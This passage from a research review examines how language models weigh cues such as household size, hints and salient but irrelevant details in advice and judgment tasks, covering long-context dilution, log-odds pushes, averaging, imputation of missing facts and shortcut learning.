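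Family circumstances therefore had some influence even when the prompt gave all the main financial facts, while gender and ethnicity had little. Claude gave slightly less cautious advice to women than to otherwise identical men, Gemini gave slightly more cautious advice to clients who weren't white, and Agliata and Hasso detected no effect of either cue in GPT 5.5. They warn that their complete, orderly prompts may have weakened the influence of gender and ethnicity, and propose withholding one financial fact at a time to see whether that influence grows.

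### Facts a model can find but doesn't use

When a model's advice barely changes with income, the model may have overlooked the figure or read it and given it little weight. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, told these apart by testing, in separate requests, whether a model could find a fact and whether the fact affected its judgment.

They used material from the annual reports of 12 US companies. They added a paragraph to each that disclosed a specific risk, such as a large legal settlement or a loan condition that the company was close to breaching. They measured this cue's influence as a swing, which is the model's judgment with the paragraph minus its average judgment with five neutral paragraphs of the same length in its place.

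Liu and Liu then lengthened the document from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) by adding accounting and legal prose unrelated to the company. The relevant information stayed the same, so a sensible reader would have had no reason to give the disclosure more or less weight.

| Document length (tokens) | Qwen3.5 9B: rise in probability of recommending a sale | Qwen3.8-max: rise in estimated probability of default |
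|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3.2 points | 6.1 points |
| 8,000 | 0.5 points | 3.8 points |
| 32,000 | 0.1 points | 4.6 points |
| 128,000 | 0.4 points | 3.2 points |

Qwen3.5 9B is a small open-weight model, and Qwen3.8-max is a larger commercial one. Liu and Liu also inserted ten irrelevant paragraphs for each company to see how much any added paragraph might change the answer. At 32,000 tokens and above, the disclosure had no more effect on the small model's answer than the irrelevant paragraphs did. But when Liu and Liu asked it directly about the risk, the small model gave the correct facts for all 12 companies at every length.

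The evidence is weaker for the larger model. Its response roughly halved, but with only 12 companies, that difference could be due to chance. A 27-billion-parameter model in the same family as the small one still responded clearly at 128,000 tokens, though its response had fallen from 10.5 points to 3.4. Greater capability seems to delay the loss, but these experiments don't establish whether it eventually prevents the loss.

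Liu and Liu also wrote seven versions of each disclosure, from nearly harmless to close to default. In a 2,000-token document, the small model's probability of recommending a sale was 23 points higher for the worst version than for the mildest. In a 128,000-token document, it was only 4 points higher. The model still ordered pairs of versions correctly 79% of the time in the long document, compared with 93% in the short one.

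Fading influence alone does not explain one result. The small model in the table is a base model, which has not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. In the version with that training, the disclosure still had some influence in longer documents, but the direction depended on the layout. The bad news made the model 3 to 5 points less likely to recommend a sale when the unrelated text came before the company's material, but 1 to 2 points more likely when the text came after it. Liu and Liu have no explanation for this.

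Another test used 20 real annual reports, with disclosures the companies had written themselves. Removing the disclosure from a short excerpt changed the 27-billion-parameter model's judgment by 3.7 points on average, although the statistical interval just included zero. Removing it from the full report changed nothing, even though the model could retrieve the disclosure in all 20 cases. The other information about the company in a full report could reasonably dilute the effect of one paragraph. The main experiment avoids this problem because the added text was unrelated.

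Distance from the question doesn't seem to explain the loss. In documents of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, placing the disclosure within 1,000 tokens of the question did not restore its influence, but a short structured restatement of the key facts just before the question did. The small model's internal representation of the risk at the disclosure's position was also about as strong in long documents as in short ones. The model seems to fail to carry that information into its decision.

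Liu and Liu's results show that relevant facts can lose influence on a model's decision when the prompt is long, even though they are still in it. An investor who adds pages of background may therefore get advice that reflects less of their finances. Liu and Liu did not measure whether another cue gained influence as the disclosure lost it, so their results don't show one conspicuous cue taking over.

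### When the wrong cue outweighs the right one

In a simple puzzle outside finance, a model uses the decisive fact but gives it too little weight. Someone wants their car washed at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. They have to drive, because the car needs to be there. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gives examples in which Gemini and DeepSeek recommend walking when the distance is 50 metres, and attributes the error to the salience of the stated distance.

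The experiments in *The Model Says Walk* (2026) varied the distance and compared the car wash with a coffee shop, where walking is a good answer. The need to bring the car raised the odds of driving by a factor of at least seven, and this effect was roughly constant across distances. But in six of the models, a short distance favoured walking even more strongly, so they switched to driving only once the distance reached a threshold, which fell between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. These models weighed the need for the car against distance, when it should have settled the question. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, correctly preferred driving.

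Zheng's experiment with images is a more extreme case, because the cue that shifted the models' choices was irrelevant. We can calculate the best choice from the payoffs. A good stock paid $10 with a probability of 75% and lost $10 otherwise, while a bad stock had the opposite odds. If p is the probability that the stock is good, its expected payoff is 10p − 5 dollars. The bond always paid $3, so a model trying to earn the most should choose the stock only when p is above 0.8.

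At the start, p is 0.5. One $10 payoff raises it to 0.75, which still isn't enough to justify choosing the stock, and a second raises it to 0.9. An investor who disliked risk would want even better odds. Yet the models chose the stock in 46% of trials, much more often than their own stated probabilities justified. They chose it slightly less than 40% of the time after the most negative images and about 52% after the most positive ones. At the same stated probability, they were more likely to choose the stock after a positive image.

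The images therefore pushed the models' choices further from their stated probabilities or closer to them, depending on the mood of the picture. But the images caused only part of the gap. A large gap remained when Zheng removed them and simply asked the models to choose. The gap also remained when he told the models to base the decision only on the stated probability.

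## Does the model change its rule, or apply the same rule to fewer facts?

When household size moves a recommendation more in a short prompt than in a long one, the model may have changed its rule, or it may be applying the same rule to fewer facts. The rule changes only if the model stops combining facts and decides by a single cue, here household size. A model with a fixed rule could produce the same pattern. It might give household size the same weight every time, which changes the answer more often when the other facts don't already settle it. It might average the facts it has, so that each one counts for more when there are fewer of them. Or it might guess the missing facts from household size.

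### A constant push

The simplest fixed rule starts from a standard recommendation and adds or subtracts a set number of percentage points for each fact. If a household of five always lowers the recommended share in stocks by 4 points, that effect stays at 4 points however much else the prompt leaves out. Balasubramanian's results rule this out for Llama-3.1-8B, since the average gap between personas rose from 4.78 to 10.34 points as the prompt gave fewer facts.

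A cue with a constant effect could still explain the rise if the model adds evidence in log-odds rather than probabilities. The *log-odds* of an answer with probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which is 0 at a probability of 0.50 and about 2.94 at 0.95. Suppose a cue adds 1.5 to the log-odds. It would raise a probability of 0.95 to about 0.988, a gain of less than 4 percentage points, but it would raise a probability of 0.50 to about 0.818, a gain of almost 32. The cue adds the same amount to the log-odds in both cases, but the probability changes much more when the other evidence leaves the answer uncertain.

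The recommended share in stocks is an amount rather than a probability, but the model still has to pick it from several candidate figures. Suppose the candidates are 40%, 60% and 80%, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 based on the client's finances. If the household is large, the model doubles the weight on 40% relative to the other two. Over many runs, the average recommendation falls from 60% to about 59%. With no financial facts, all three candidates might be equally likely, and the same doubling would lower the average from 60% to 55%. The effect of household size would be about five times as large, even though the model treats household size exactly as before.

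Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of push in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*. They gave three small models multiple-choice exam questions, with or without a sentence saying that a professor, a friend or the user's dog favoured a particular option. For each model, they ran each of 800 questions hundreds of times in each condition and compared the log-odds of the named option. On average, the hint shifted the log-odds by about the same amount whether the option had started with a 10% chance or a 90% chance. When they regressed the log-odds with the hint on the log-odds without it, the slopes ranged from 0.92 to 1.09, where a slope of 1 means a constant push.

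For Qwen 3.5 2B, the dog's opinion added an average of 2.40 to the log-odds and the professor's added 3.86. An increase of 2.40 raises an option's probability from 50% to about 92%, but from 90% only to 99%. The effects varied widely between questions, but the questions on which a model gave way to the dog were mostly ones on which it also gave way to the friend.

The models also favored the hinted option when the hint was worthless. In one version, the prompt described a predictor that was right 25% of the time on four-option questions and otherwise chose at random among the wrong options. That is no better than guessing, so a model following Bayes' rule would ignore it. The log-odds of the hinted option still rose by 2.70 for Qwen and by 1.59 for the second model, Gemma 4 E2B. When the prompt described the predictor as never right, they rose by 2.00 and 1.72. Both models could use more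 direct negative evidence, since they moved away from an option when told that a professor thought it was wrong.

Guo and colleagues also showed how training could create such a tendency. They trained a small network on an artificial task and rewarded it equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one. It learned to follow both, but the informative one more. They couldn't check whether the three language models had developed the tendency this way.

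These results show that a constant push can occur, but not that household size exerts one. The models had only 2 to 4 billion parameters, and their uncertainty came from the difficulty of the questions, not from missing facts. The hints also named an answer outright, whereas household size only suggests one.

A shopping experiment with a subtler cue gives a less clear result. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models to choose between a standard and a premium version of the same product. Some prompts framed the purchase as a treat or an upgrade, and others framed it as a routine replacement. The average model chose the premium version more than twice as often with the first framing as with the second. In seven open-weight models, the framing had more effect when the model's choice under a neutral prompt was less certain.

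A constant push in log-odds would produce that pattern in how often the models choose the premium product, and the study's text describes the pattern in those terms. But the chart's caption describes the framing effect in log-odds. If the caption is right, the push shrank as the model became more certain. Sun and colleagues favour a different explanation, in which the framing changes how the model classifies the purchase and matters most when the type of purchase is unclear.

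### Averaging the available facts

The psychologist Norman Anderson argued in *Foundations of Information Integration Theory* (1981) that people often average information instead of adding it up. Their judgment is a weighted average of the cues and their initial opinion. Removing a cue therefore increases the relative weight of everything that remains, even if the person's view of each remaining cue stays the same.

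Suppose the initial opinion, household size and each of the eight financial facts have a weight of 1. Household size then has 1/10 of the total weight with all eight facts present, 1/3 with one and 1/2 with none, so the swing it causes should grow 3.3-fold with one fact and fivefold with none. In Balasubramanian's experiment, the average gap between personas grew only 1.69-fold and 2.16-fold.

Unequal weights easily fit both results. If the persona counts as one cue, and its weight and that of the initial opinion add up to 1, the factor of 2.16 requires the eight facts to have a combined weight of 1.16. The factor of 1.69 requires the last remaining fact to have a weight of about 0.28, almost twice the average for the eight. Those weights are plausible, but two adjustable numbers can always match two observations, so the results for two to seven facts would be a better test.

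The comparison also depends on what the gap measures. By the earlier rough calculation, identity's consistent influence may have grown about tenfold. If so, equal-weight averaging would underpredict the rise rather than overpredict it.

Averaging also predicts that adding a middling cue will lower the score of a strong case and raise that of a weak one, because it pulls the average towards the middle. If the cue instead added a constant amount, it would move both scores in the same direction, whatever scale they were measured on. The reversal in the school-counselling experiment by Adamczyk and colleagues fits the averaging prediction, though averaging isn't the only possible explanation. Being from an immigrant family lowered the score of a student with a positive description but raised that of a student with an average record.

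More direct evidence comes from Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. They measured how strongly a model favoured each possible answer to a problem, then gave it an answer from an outside source. In one of their examples, a calculator reports 137 for a sum whose correct answer is 127. They describe the result as

final log-odds = b × original log-odds + push

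where the log-odds compare the proposed answer with an alternative. If b is 1, the model simply adds the new evidence to what it already believed. On arithmetic problems, b was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models tested, so new evidence also reduced the influence of the model's original view.

Suppose there are only two possible answers, b is 0.4 and the push is 1.5. If the model already gives the proposed answer a probability of 0.95, its log-odds fall from 2.94 to 0.4 × 2.94 + 1.5 = 2.68, a probability of about 0.94. Mild support for an answer makes the model slightly less confident in it, as averaging predicts. Kawada and Kellis also found that several pieces of evidence together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

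This conflicts with the slopes near 1 that Guo and colleagues found. The difference may arise because their models reasoned at length before answering and could work out their original view again. Kawada and Kellis instead read the probabilities of candidate answers at the point where the model would answer. Also, one study compared options across different questions, while the other compared candidates for the same problem. Whether a model adds or averages may therefore depend on the task and on how much it reasons. It also depended on the source in the arithmetic experiment, where a model kept more of its original view when a user proposed the answer than when a tool did.

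### Guessing the missing facts

If the model imputes the client's spending or debts, household size influences the advice in two ways:

swing = direct effect + (effect of the missing fact × difference in the model's guess)

Suppose a model recommends 4 percentage points less in stocks for a household of five than for a household of one when the prompt gives the same spending for both. It also recommends 3 points less for each extra $1,000 of monthly spending. If the prompt leaves spending out, the model estimates that the larger household spends $2,000 more a month, so the difference grows to 4 + 3 × 2 = 10 points, even though the model's rule for turning finances into advice hasn't changed.

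Imputation should increase the influence only of cues that the model associates with the missing facts. This fits Balasubramanian's finding that household size was the only attribute whose influence reliably grew. Averaging would also increase the influence of gender, by the same factor as household size's, but the experiment could have missed such an increase.

*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* shows such guesses directly, in 31,734 responses from GPT-4o. The finances the model invented averaged 264,700 rupees for men and 165,400 rupees for comparable women, a gap of 60.1%.

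The median estimate was 27,000 rupees for men and 25,000 for women, a difference of only 8%. Older clients probably account for much of the average, because the model's wealth estimates averaged about 699,000 rupees at age 70 and under 5,000 at age 18. Gender therefore had a large effect on some estimates and little or none on many others.

The model also filled gaps with defaults unrelated to gender. When the prompt didn't mention employment, the model apparently assumed the person was unemployed. Its average estimate of monthly income was then about 1,000 rupees, much closer to its estimate for unemployed people (about 260) than to its estimate for employed people (about 37,000). When the prompt didn't mention caste, its estimates resembled those for the relatively advantaged General category.

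The district results are weak evidence that the model relies on gender only when it lacks better information. Adding the client's district to the prompt appeared to shrink the gender gap in initial resources to 2.5%, but those prompts covered only young clients, for whom the estimates were small anyway. Another table in the study also lists the average for women in these prompts as about 16,100 rupees instead of 23,000, which would make the gap about 46%. Adding caste reduced the gap from 99,300 to 77,900 rupees but didn't shrink it in percentage terms.

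None of this proves that the guesses determine the advice, since gender could influence both separately. The same is true of the household-related debts and incomes that Llama invented in its rationales. Cues can also influence a decision without changing the model's stated beliefs, as the pictures in Zheng's experiment did. So a model might report the same spending estimate for both households and still give them different advice.

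### Switching to a single cue

If the model switches to judging by household size alone, the facts that remain in the prompt should lose influence. If it averages the facts, they should gain influence, and if it applies a constant push, their influence should stay the same. Identity has the most influence in the condition with no financial facts, but that condition can't distinguish these possibilities because it contains no other facts whose influence could change.

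In Balasubramanian's prompts with a single fact, the gap between personas was smaller when that fact was the investor's appetite for risk than when it was a typical financial fact. If the model had switched to judging only by identity, the gap would have been the same whichever fact remained.

The model might still follow a ranked rule, using appetite for risk when the prompt gives it and household size otherwise. It would then judge by one cue at a time without ever changing its rule. But under that rule, household size would have no effect when all eight facts are present, so the gap of 4.78 points would have to come from something else, such as noise.

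Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, tested something similar by having models answer survey questions on behalf of real people, using up to 15 demographic attributes and eight of each person's earlier answers. They then counted how many of the real differences between groups, such as richer and poorer respondents, the models reproduced. A difference counted only if it was at least 5 percentage points and statistically reliable.

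When the profile was cut from 15 attributes to as few as four, the share of differences that the typical model reproduced fell by at most 2.5 percentage points for the attributes that remained and by 7.6 to 14.0 points for those that were removed. The remaining attributes kept most of their influence, and there is no sign that the model came to rely on a single one.

The remaining attributes don't seem to have gained influence either, which counts against averaging. With equal weights, one attribute's weight would rise from 1/24 to 1/13 when the profile shrinks from 15 attributes to four. The models' group differences were typically only about a fifth as large as the real ones, so nearly doubling an attribute's weight should have pushed more of them past the 5-point threshold. Removing the earlier answers also made little difference. In the larger set of comparisons, the models reproduced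 40% of the differences without those answers and about 42% with eight of them.

The attributes of real people are correlated, though, so removing income from the profile also removes part of the difference between people with more and less education. That loss could hide an increase in the weight the models give education. The models were also imitating people, not advising them, and an attribute may have a different effect in each task.

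The shopping experiment gives another reason to doubt that models generally change their rule. Under both framings, all ten models that Sun and colleagues tested for this were less likely to choose the premium product as its price rose and more likely to choose it as its quality rose. On average, doubling its price relative to the standard product lowered the premium share by 15 percentage points, and doubling its relative quality raised that share by 44. The framing changed how strongly some models responded to price or quality, but not in a consistent direction. Because the experiment withheld no facts, it shows only that a persuasive cue needn't displace the others.

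### An experiment to separate the explanations

The results rule out a constant push in percentage points and make a complete switch unlikely. They are consistent with a constant push in log-odds, averaging with unequal weights, imputation, or a mixture of these. The experiments can't distinguish these explanations because removing facts also makes the model less certain. A better experiment would vary the number of facts and the model's certainty independently.

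Researchers could ask the model to choose between a portfolio with 40% in stocks and one with 70%, and measure the swing in log-odds. With 500 runs per prompt, as Guo and colleagues used for two of their models, the standard error of the swing for one client would be about 0.13 if the model chose each portfolio about half the time.

Some clients should have eight facts that clearly favour one portfolio. Others should have eight facts that conflict, so that the model chooses each portfolio about half the time. If household size adds a constant push in log-odds, changing it will shift the log-odds by the same amount for both kinds of client, and for clients described only by household size. The change should then affect how often the model chooses each portfolio as much for the clients with conflicting facts as for those described only by household size, provided that the model is equally undecided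 about both groups.

The next step is to remove different groups of facts. Household size should help the model guess income, spending and debt, but it should reveal little about investing experience, job security or time horizon. Researchers could check this by asking the model to estimate each fact in a separate request. They should replace the removed facts with neutral text of the same length, because Liu and Liu found that length alone can weaken a fact's influence. Removing three facts at a time makes averaging easier to detect. If ten facts have equal weights, removing three raises household size's share of the total weight from 1/10 to 1/7, an increase of 43%, while removing one raises it by only 11%.

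The prompts should also vary the client's willingness to take risk, which stays in view throughout, and include a cue with no financial meaning, such as the colour of the client's folder. The explanations then predict different changes in the swings:

| Swing in log-odds | Constant push | Averaging | Imputation | Switch to household size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household size, without income, spending and debt | Same | Larger | Larger | Larger |
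| Household size, without experience, job security and time horizon | Same | Larger | About the same | Larger |
| Willingness to take risk, without either group | Same | Larger | Depends on what it suggests about the missing facts | Smaller |
| Folder colour, without either group | Same | Larger, if it had any effect | Same | Little or none |

The table's entries for a switch apply only if removing three facts is enough to trigger it. If it isn't, the researchers would have to remove more, while keeping at least one fact whose influence they can measure. If the model is averaging, the swings for household size, willingness to take risk and folder colour should all grow by the same factor within each condition, which is a stricter prediction than the one in the table.

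A final variation would test imputation without restoring any facts about the individual client. When income, spending and debt are missing, the prompt could add that they don't differ by household size among this adviser's clients. If the model had been inferring them from household size, the extra swing should then disappear. If the swing stays just as large, imputation can explain it only if the model ignored the statement. To check for that, the researchers should also ask the model, in separate requests, to estimate the missing figures for large and small households, and see whether the estimates now match.

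## Why does a model pick a salient cue over a more reliable one?

A model learns in training how much weight to give each cue, whether it adds up its cues, averages them or guesses the missing facts. Research on *shortcut learning* shows that training can give a feature (the machine-learning term for a cue) too much weight because it is easy to use, even when the same data contain a more reliable one. The basic experiments used small networks and image classifiers, but researchers have since found similar shortcuts in language models.

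### Two rules that fit the same data

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give the general account in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. In their simplest example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures arranged the same way. When position no longer matched shape, it did no better than guessing, because it had relied on position rather than shape.

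The network couldn't have worked out from the training pictures which rule its designers intended, because shape and position both gave the right answer every time. So did counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test drawn from the same source as the training data can't expose the shortcut, because the error appears only when the easy feature stops predicting the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from familiar hospitals but surprisingly badly on those from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its prediction.

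Word overlap is a well-known example in language. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", and contains all its words. "The actor was paid by the judge" contains them too, but doesn't imply it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested four models trained on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs. All four scored well on MNLI's test set. On new pairs with high overlap, they almost always answered that the first sentence implied the second. On the pairs where that answer was wrong, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT, the strongest of the four, scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object.

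The training data rewarded the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI examples that supported it and 261 that contradicted it, so it was right in 89% of these cases. A model could also get 133 of the exceptions right with another crude rule about the word "not", which leaves only 128 examples that reward attention to grammar. Other tests had shown that BERT could tell subjects from objects, so it didn't lack the ability to use grammar. Adding training examples that broke the overlap rule also made its errors less severe. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) lists high word overlap among eight features that can still pull more recent models towards a particular answer.

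### Predictivity and availability

Grammar would have been right more often than word overlap, so reliability alone can't explain what these models learned. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the right label in the training data, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Predictivity is much like cue validity in research on human judgment. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) had already shown that networks sometimes favour an easier feature over a more predictive one. The experiments in the 2023 paper vary the two properties independently to measure how they trade off.

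Each example in its artificial data belongs to one of two classes and has two hidden numbers, a "core" feature and a "shortcut". The sign of the core feature indicates the correct class 90% of the time, and the shortcut is usually set to be less reliable. The network receives 100 inputs instead of the two numbers themselves. To create these inputs, the experimenters multiply each number by an availability factor, spread it across the 100 inputs in a random pattern and add the two patterns together. If the shortcut's factor is 64 times the core feature's, a change in the shortcut alters the inputs 64 times as much as an equal change in the core feature. This makes the shortcut more conspicuous but no more informative, so an ideal classifier would ignore the difference in availability.

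After training, the network classified 900 test cases that evenly covered the combinations of the two features. Its *reliance* is how closely its answers follow the shortcut minus how closely they follow the core feature. This runs from −1 for a network that uses only the core feature to +1 for one that uses only the shortcut. Then

bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

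The subtraction matters because it is usually right to give the shortcut some weight. Hermann and colleagues built in a correlation of 0.6 between the two features within each class. With that correlation, and predictivities of 0.9 for the core feature and 0.85 for the shortcut, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut, and its reliance is about −0.67. The weights differ much more than the predictivities because the shortcut mostly repeats what the core feature already shows, just as household size adds little to a prompt that also gives income and spending.

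When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks preferred the more available one. They were also biased towards a shortcut with a predictivity of only 0.85 when it was 64 times as available as the core feature. Hermann and colleagues conclude that networks can rely more on a sufficiently available feature than on a more predictive one. But a positive bias doesn't prove this by itself, because it shows only that a network relies on the shortcut more than is optimal. The network they illustrate had a bias of 0.53. Added to an optimal reliance of −0.67, this would give a reliance of −0.14, so the network would use the shortcut far too much but still slightly less than the core feature.

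Deeper networks also had a larger bias. Linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of their inputs, had almost none, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

The same pattern appeared in photographs of land birds and waterbirds on land and water backgrounds. The bird indicated the right label 99% of the time. But as the background became more predictive in training, the accuracy of ResNet-18, an image classifier, on birds with the wrong background fell much further than an optimal classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or turning the background grey made the classifier rely more on the bird. None of these changes alters how reliably the background predicts the label, so they must work by changing how available the cues are.

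### Why an easy feature wins

The theoretical explanation uses the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much training a network on one example changes its output for another. For very wide networks, this kernel stays nearly constant during training and determines what the network learns. It can be broken down into patterns called *eigenfunctions*, each with an *eigenvalue*. The network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster.

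Hermann and colleagues asked how much the learned function changes when one feature is stretched slightly. In a linear network, it is equally sensitive to both features, however available each one is. In a network with ReLU units, a common nonlinear type that outputs zero for negative inputs, it is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of

availability × separation

where separation is the distance between the average case in a class and the boundary between classes, in standard deviations. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to a separation of 1.28, 0.85 to 1.04 and 0.6 to 0.25. A shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 therefore overtakes the core feature once it is 1.24 times as available, and one with a predictivity of 0.6 does so at about five times. The proof covers networks with two layers and data with little variation within each class, and it approximates the kernel. The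 two sensitivities also differ only from the ninth derivative onwards, so the result shows which feature the network favours but not how strongly.

A model can also learn a shortcut because most of the training examples share it. In a typical set of bird photographs, for example, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) proved in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that, in a linear network, features of larger groups of examples have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. Those features also keep more influence after training, as long as the examples within each group vary.

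According to their formula, the network can fit both groups when inputs vary little within each group, but it fits mostly the larger group as that variation grows. Suppose 90% of the examples belong to one group and 10% to the other, and the groups' average inputs have length 1 and are perpendicular. If the variance within each group is 1, the trained network gives the larger group's feature 5.2 times the weight of the smaller group's. If the variance is 0.01, it gives the larger group's feature only 9% more weight.

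This is compatible with the finding that linear networks are nearly free of bias, because the two studies use different standards. Lim and colleagues derive the weights of the best linear fit to the training data. A network with these weights may fail badly on unusual cases even though it has learned what its data supported. Hermann and colleagues count as bias only the reliance on a cue beyond that of the optimal classifier. A model could rely on household size because it was a useful guide in the training text, because it was easy to extract, or both. Only the extra reliance due to ease would count as bias in the 2023 study.

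### From small networks to language models

Applying this to language models takes some care, because the experiments show which features a network learns when all of them are present in training, while the fallback happens when a prompt leaves facts out. Shortcut learning alone would make a model overuse household size no matter how many facts the prompt included. It could still contribute to the fallback, because a cue with too much weight can distort the answer more when there are no other facts to settle it.

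Language models also learn by predicting the next word or part of a word, not by assigning labels. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) argues that this leaves plenty of room for shortcuts. A familiar phrase, a sentence template or the general topic is often enough to predict the next word. Learning to use one of these cues lowers a model's error, even if the model hasn't learned anything about meaning. In the study's experiments, giving the model more of the difficult examples improved its predictions on new text.

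A similar trade-off between predictivity and availability also appears when developers *fine-tune* a language model, or train it further on a specific task. In 2021, Lovering and colleagues found that they could predict a feature's influence on the fine-tuned model from how easily the feature could be extracted before fine-tuning and how much evidence the new training data gave for it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) builds on this finding.

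Most language models are transformers, a design that may have its own preference for easy features. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared small transformers with simpler networks on a puzzle where the label depends on whether a hidden half of the input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings make the rule harder to find without making it less reliable. The transformers coped better with unreliable features but had trouble learning complex, highly predictive ones, even with a lot of data. The simpler networks did the opposite. The transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the design alone may not explain the difference. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports a related weakness when the noise is in the inputs instead of the labels. Transformers favour rules whose output seldom changes when one input changes, which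 can stop them from learning the true rule.

### Shortcuts inside language models

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) traced a shortcut through GPT-2, an early language model. They added one actor's name to some positive film reviews and another's to some negative ones, then fine-tuned the model to classify reviews as positive or negative. The names appeared in only about 0.3% of the training reviews.

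| Test reviews | Original name | Name linked to positive reviews | Name linked to negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84% | 97% | 54% |
| Negative | 70% | 33% | 87% |

The percentages show how often the model judged the review correctly. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misjudged every review containing an actor whose name had always gone with the opposite kind in training. Relying on the name made sense in training because it was always right, whereas the model correctly judged only 77% of reviews with their original names. Even when a name appeared in the matching kind of review only 80% of the time, it lowered accuracy on reviews of the other kind by 4 percentage points.

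Most of the effect came through a few *attention heads*, components that move information from one part of the text to another. These heads detected the name and pushed the model towards a label regardless of the rest of the review. Eshuijs and colleagues reproduced 57% of the drop in accuracy on positive reviews by copying the relevant activity from a review with the "bad" actor into the same review with a random name. Switching off these heads greatly reduced the shortcut's effect and did little harm to the model's other judgments.

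A shortcut can also override a better mechanism that the model already has. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a" and compared the scores for a right and a wrong answer. The models scored the right answer higher in only 45% to 58% of these prompts, compared with more than 90% when the "not" was absent. Adding the "not" shifted the scores in the right direction in at least 95% of cases, but often not far enough, because attention in the later layers favoured words that commonly go with the topic, such as "bird" with "fly".

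Disabling that attention raised accuracy on the negated prompts to 64–69%. Zhou and colleagues tried every starting layer and reported the best result, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. They also followed one model, OLMo 2, through its initial training. Its accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply and then recovered, which suggests that it learned the easy association before it learned to handle "not" properly. As in Liu and Liu's experiment with company reports, the relevant information was inside the model but had too little influence on the answer.

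A shortcut can also replace several steps of reasoning. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained small transformers on arithmetic problems in which a few numbers revealed something about the answer. The models were more likely to skip the intermediate steps when one of those numbers appeared.

### When the examples fit two rules

The closest parallel to the fallback comes from prompts where a language model must infer a rule from a few examples, but the examples leave the rule unclear. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted two versions of GPT-3 with sets of 16 labelled examples that fitted two rules equally well. In one set, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could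 depend on either sentiment or topic. The models then had to label texts for which the rules disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews.

Both versions strongly preferred sentiment to topic, length or punctuation. On tasks with pairs of texts, however, the base version tended to use superficial features such as word overlap, while the version trained to follow instructions used the meaning. So a model doesn't always choose the most superficial feature. Its earlier training determines which features are easy for it to use, and sentiment was evidently easy for both versions.

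These preferences were hard to change. Without help, the instruction-trained version followed the less usual rule, such as length or punctuation, in 30.5% of the deciding cases. Telling it to use that rule raised the figure to only 54.7%. Examples that ruled out the usual interpretation raised it to 51.6%, and adding an explanation to every example raised it the most, to 64.3%. The instruction didn't help the base version.

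Both models are now several years old, but later work suggests ambiguity still lowers accuracy. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) gave models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters two, four or eight examples. Accuracy was consistently higher when the examples fitted only one rule than when they fitted several. The gap generally grew with the number of examples, so extra examples helped less when they didn't rule out any of the competing rules.

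*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model. In a visual puzzle about completing a shape, the template was a grey figure. The model's rule was to delete the most frequent colour, which removed the template only because grey happened to be the most frequent colour in every example.

### The same identity, conveyed in different ways

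If ease of use matters, a fact's influence should depend on how the prompt conveys it. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues tested this with a user's age, gender and race or ethnicity (*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, 2026). They conveyed each attribute through a name or an explicit statement, in either the user's message or the system prompt (an app's background instructions to the model). They also tried adding an earlier conversation, written by a person from the group in question or by a language model imitating one. Seven models, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini, gave 10.5 million answers to questions about health, law, salaries, politics and personal disputes.

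Eight types of task and three attributes made 24 combinations. Answers differed significantly between groups in 20 of them when the user's message stated the attribute, in only one when the system prompt gave a name, and in nine when real people wrote the conversations.

A name indicates identity less certainly than an explicit statement does, so it should have somewhat less effect. But Weeber and colleagues mostly chose names for which at least 90% of the people with that name in North Carolina's voter records shared the attribute. If a name indicates gender correctly 90% of the time, a model that weighed it properly would show about 80% of the effect of an explicit statement. This uncertainty seems too small to explain why the number of combinations with significant differences fell from 20 to one, although that number is only a rough guide to the size of the differences.

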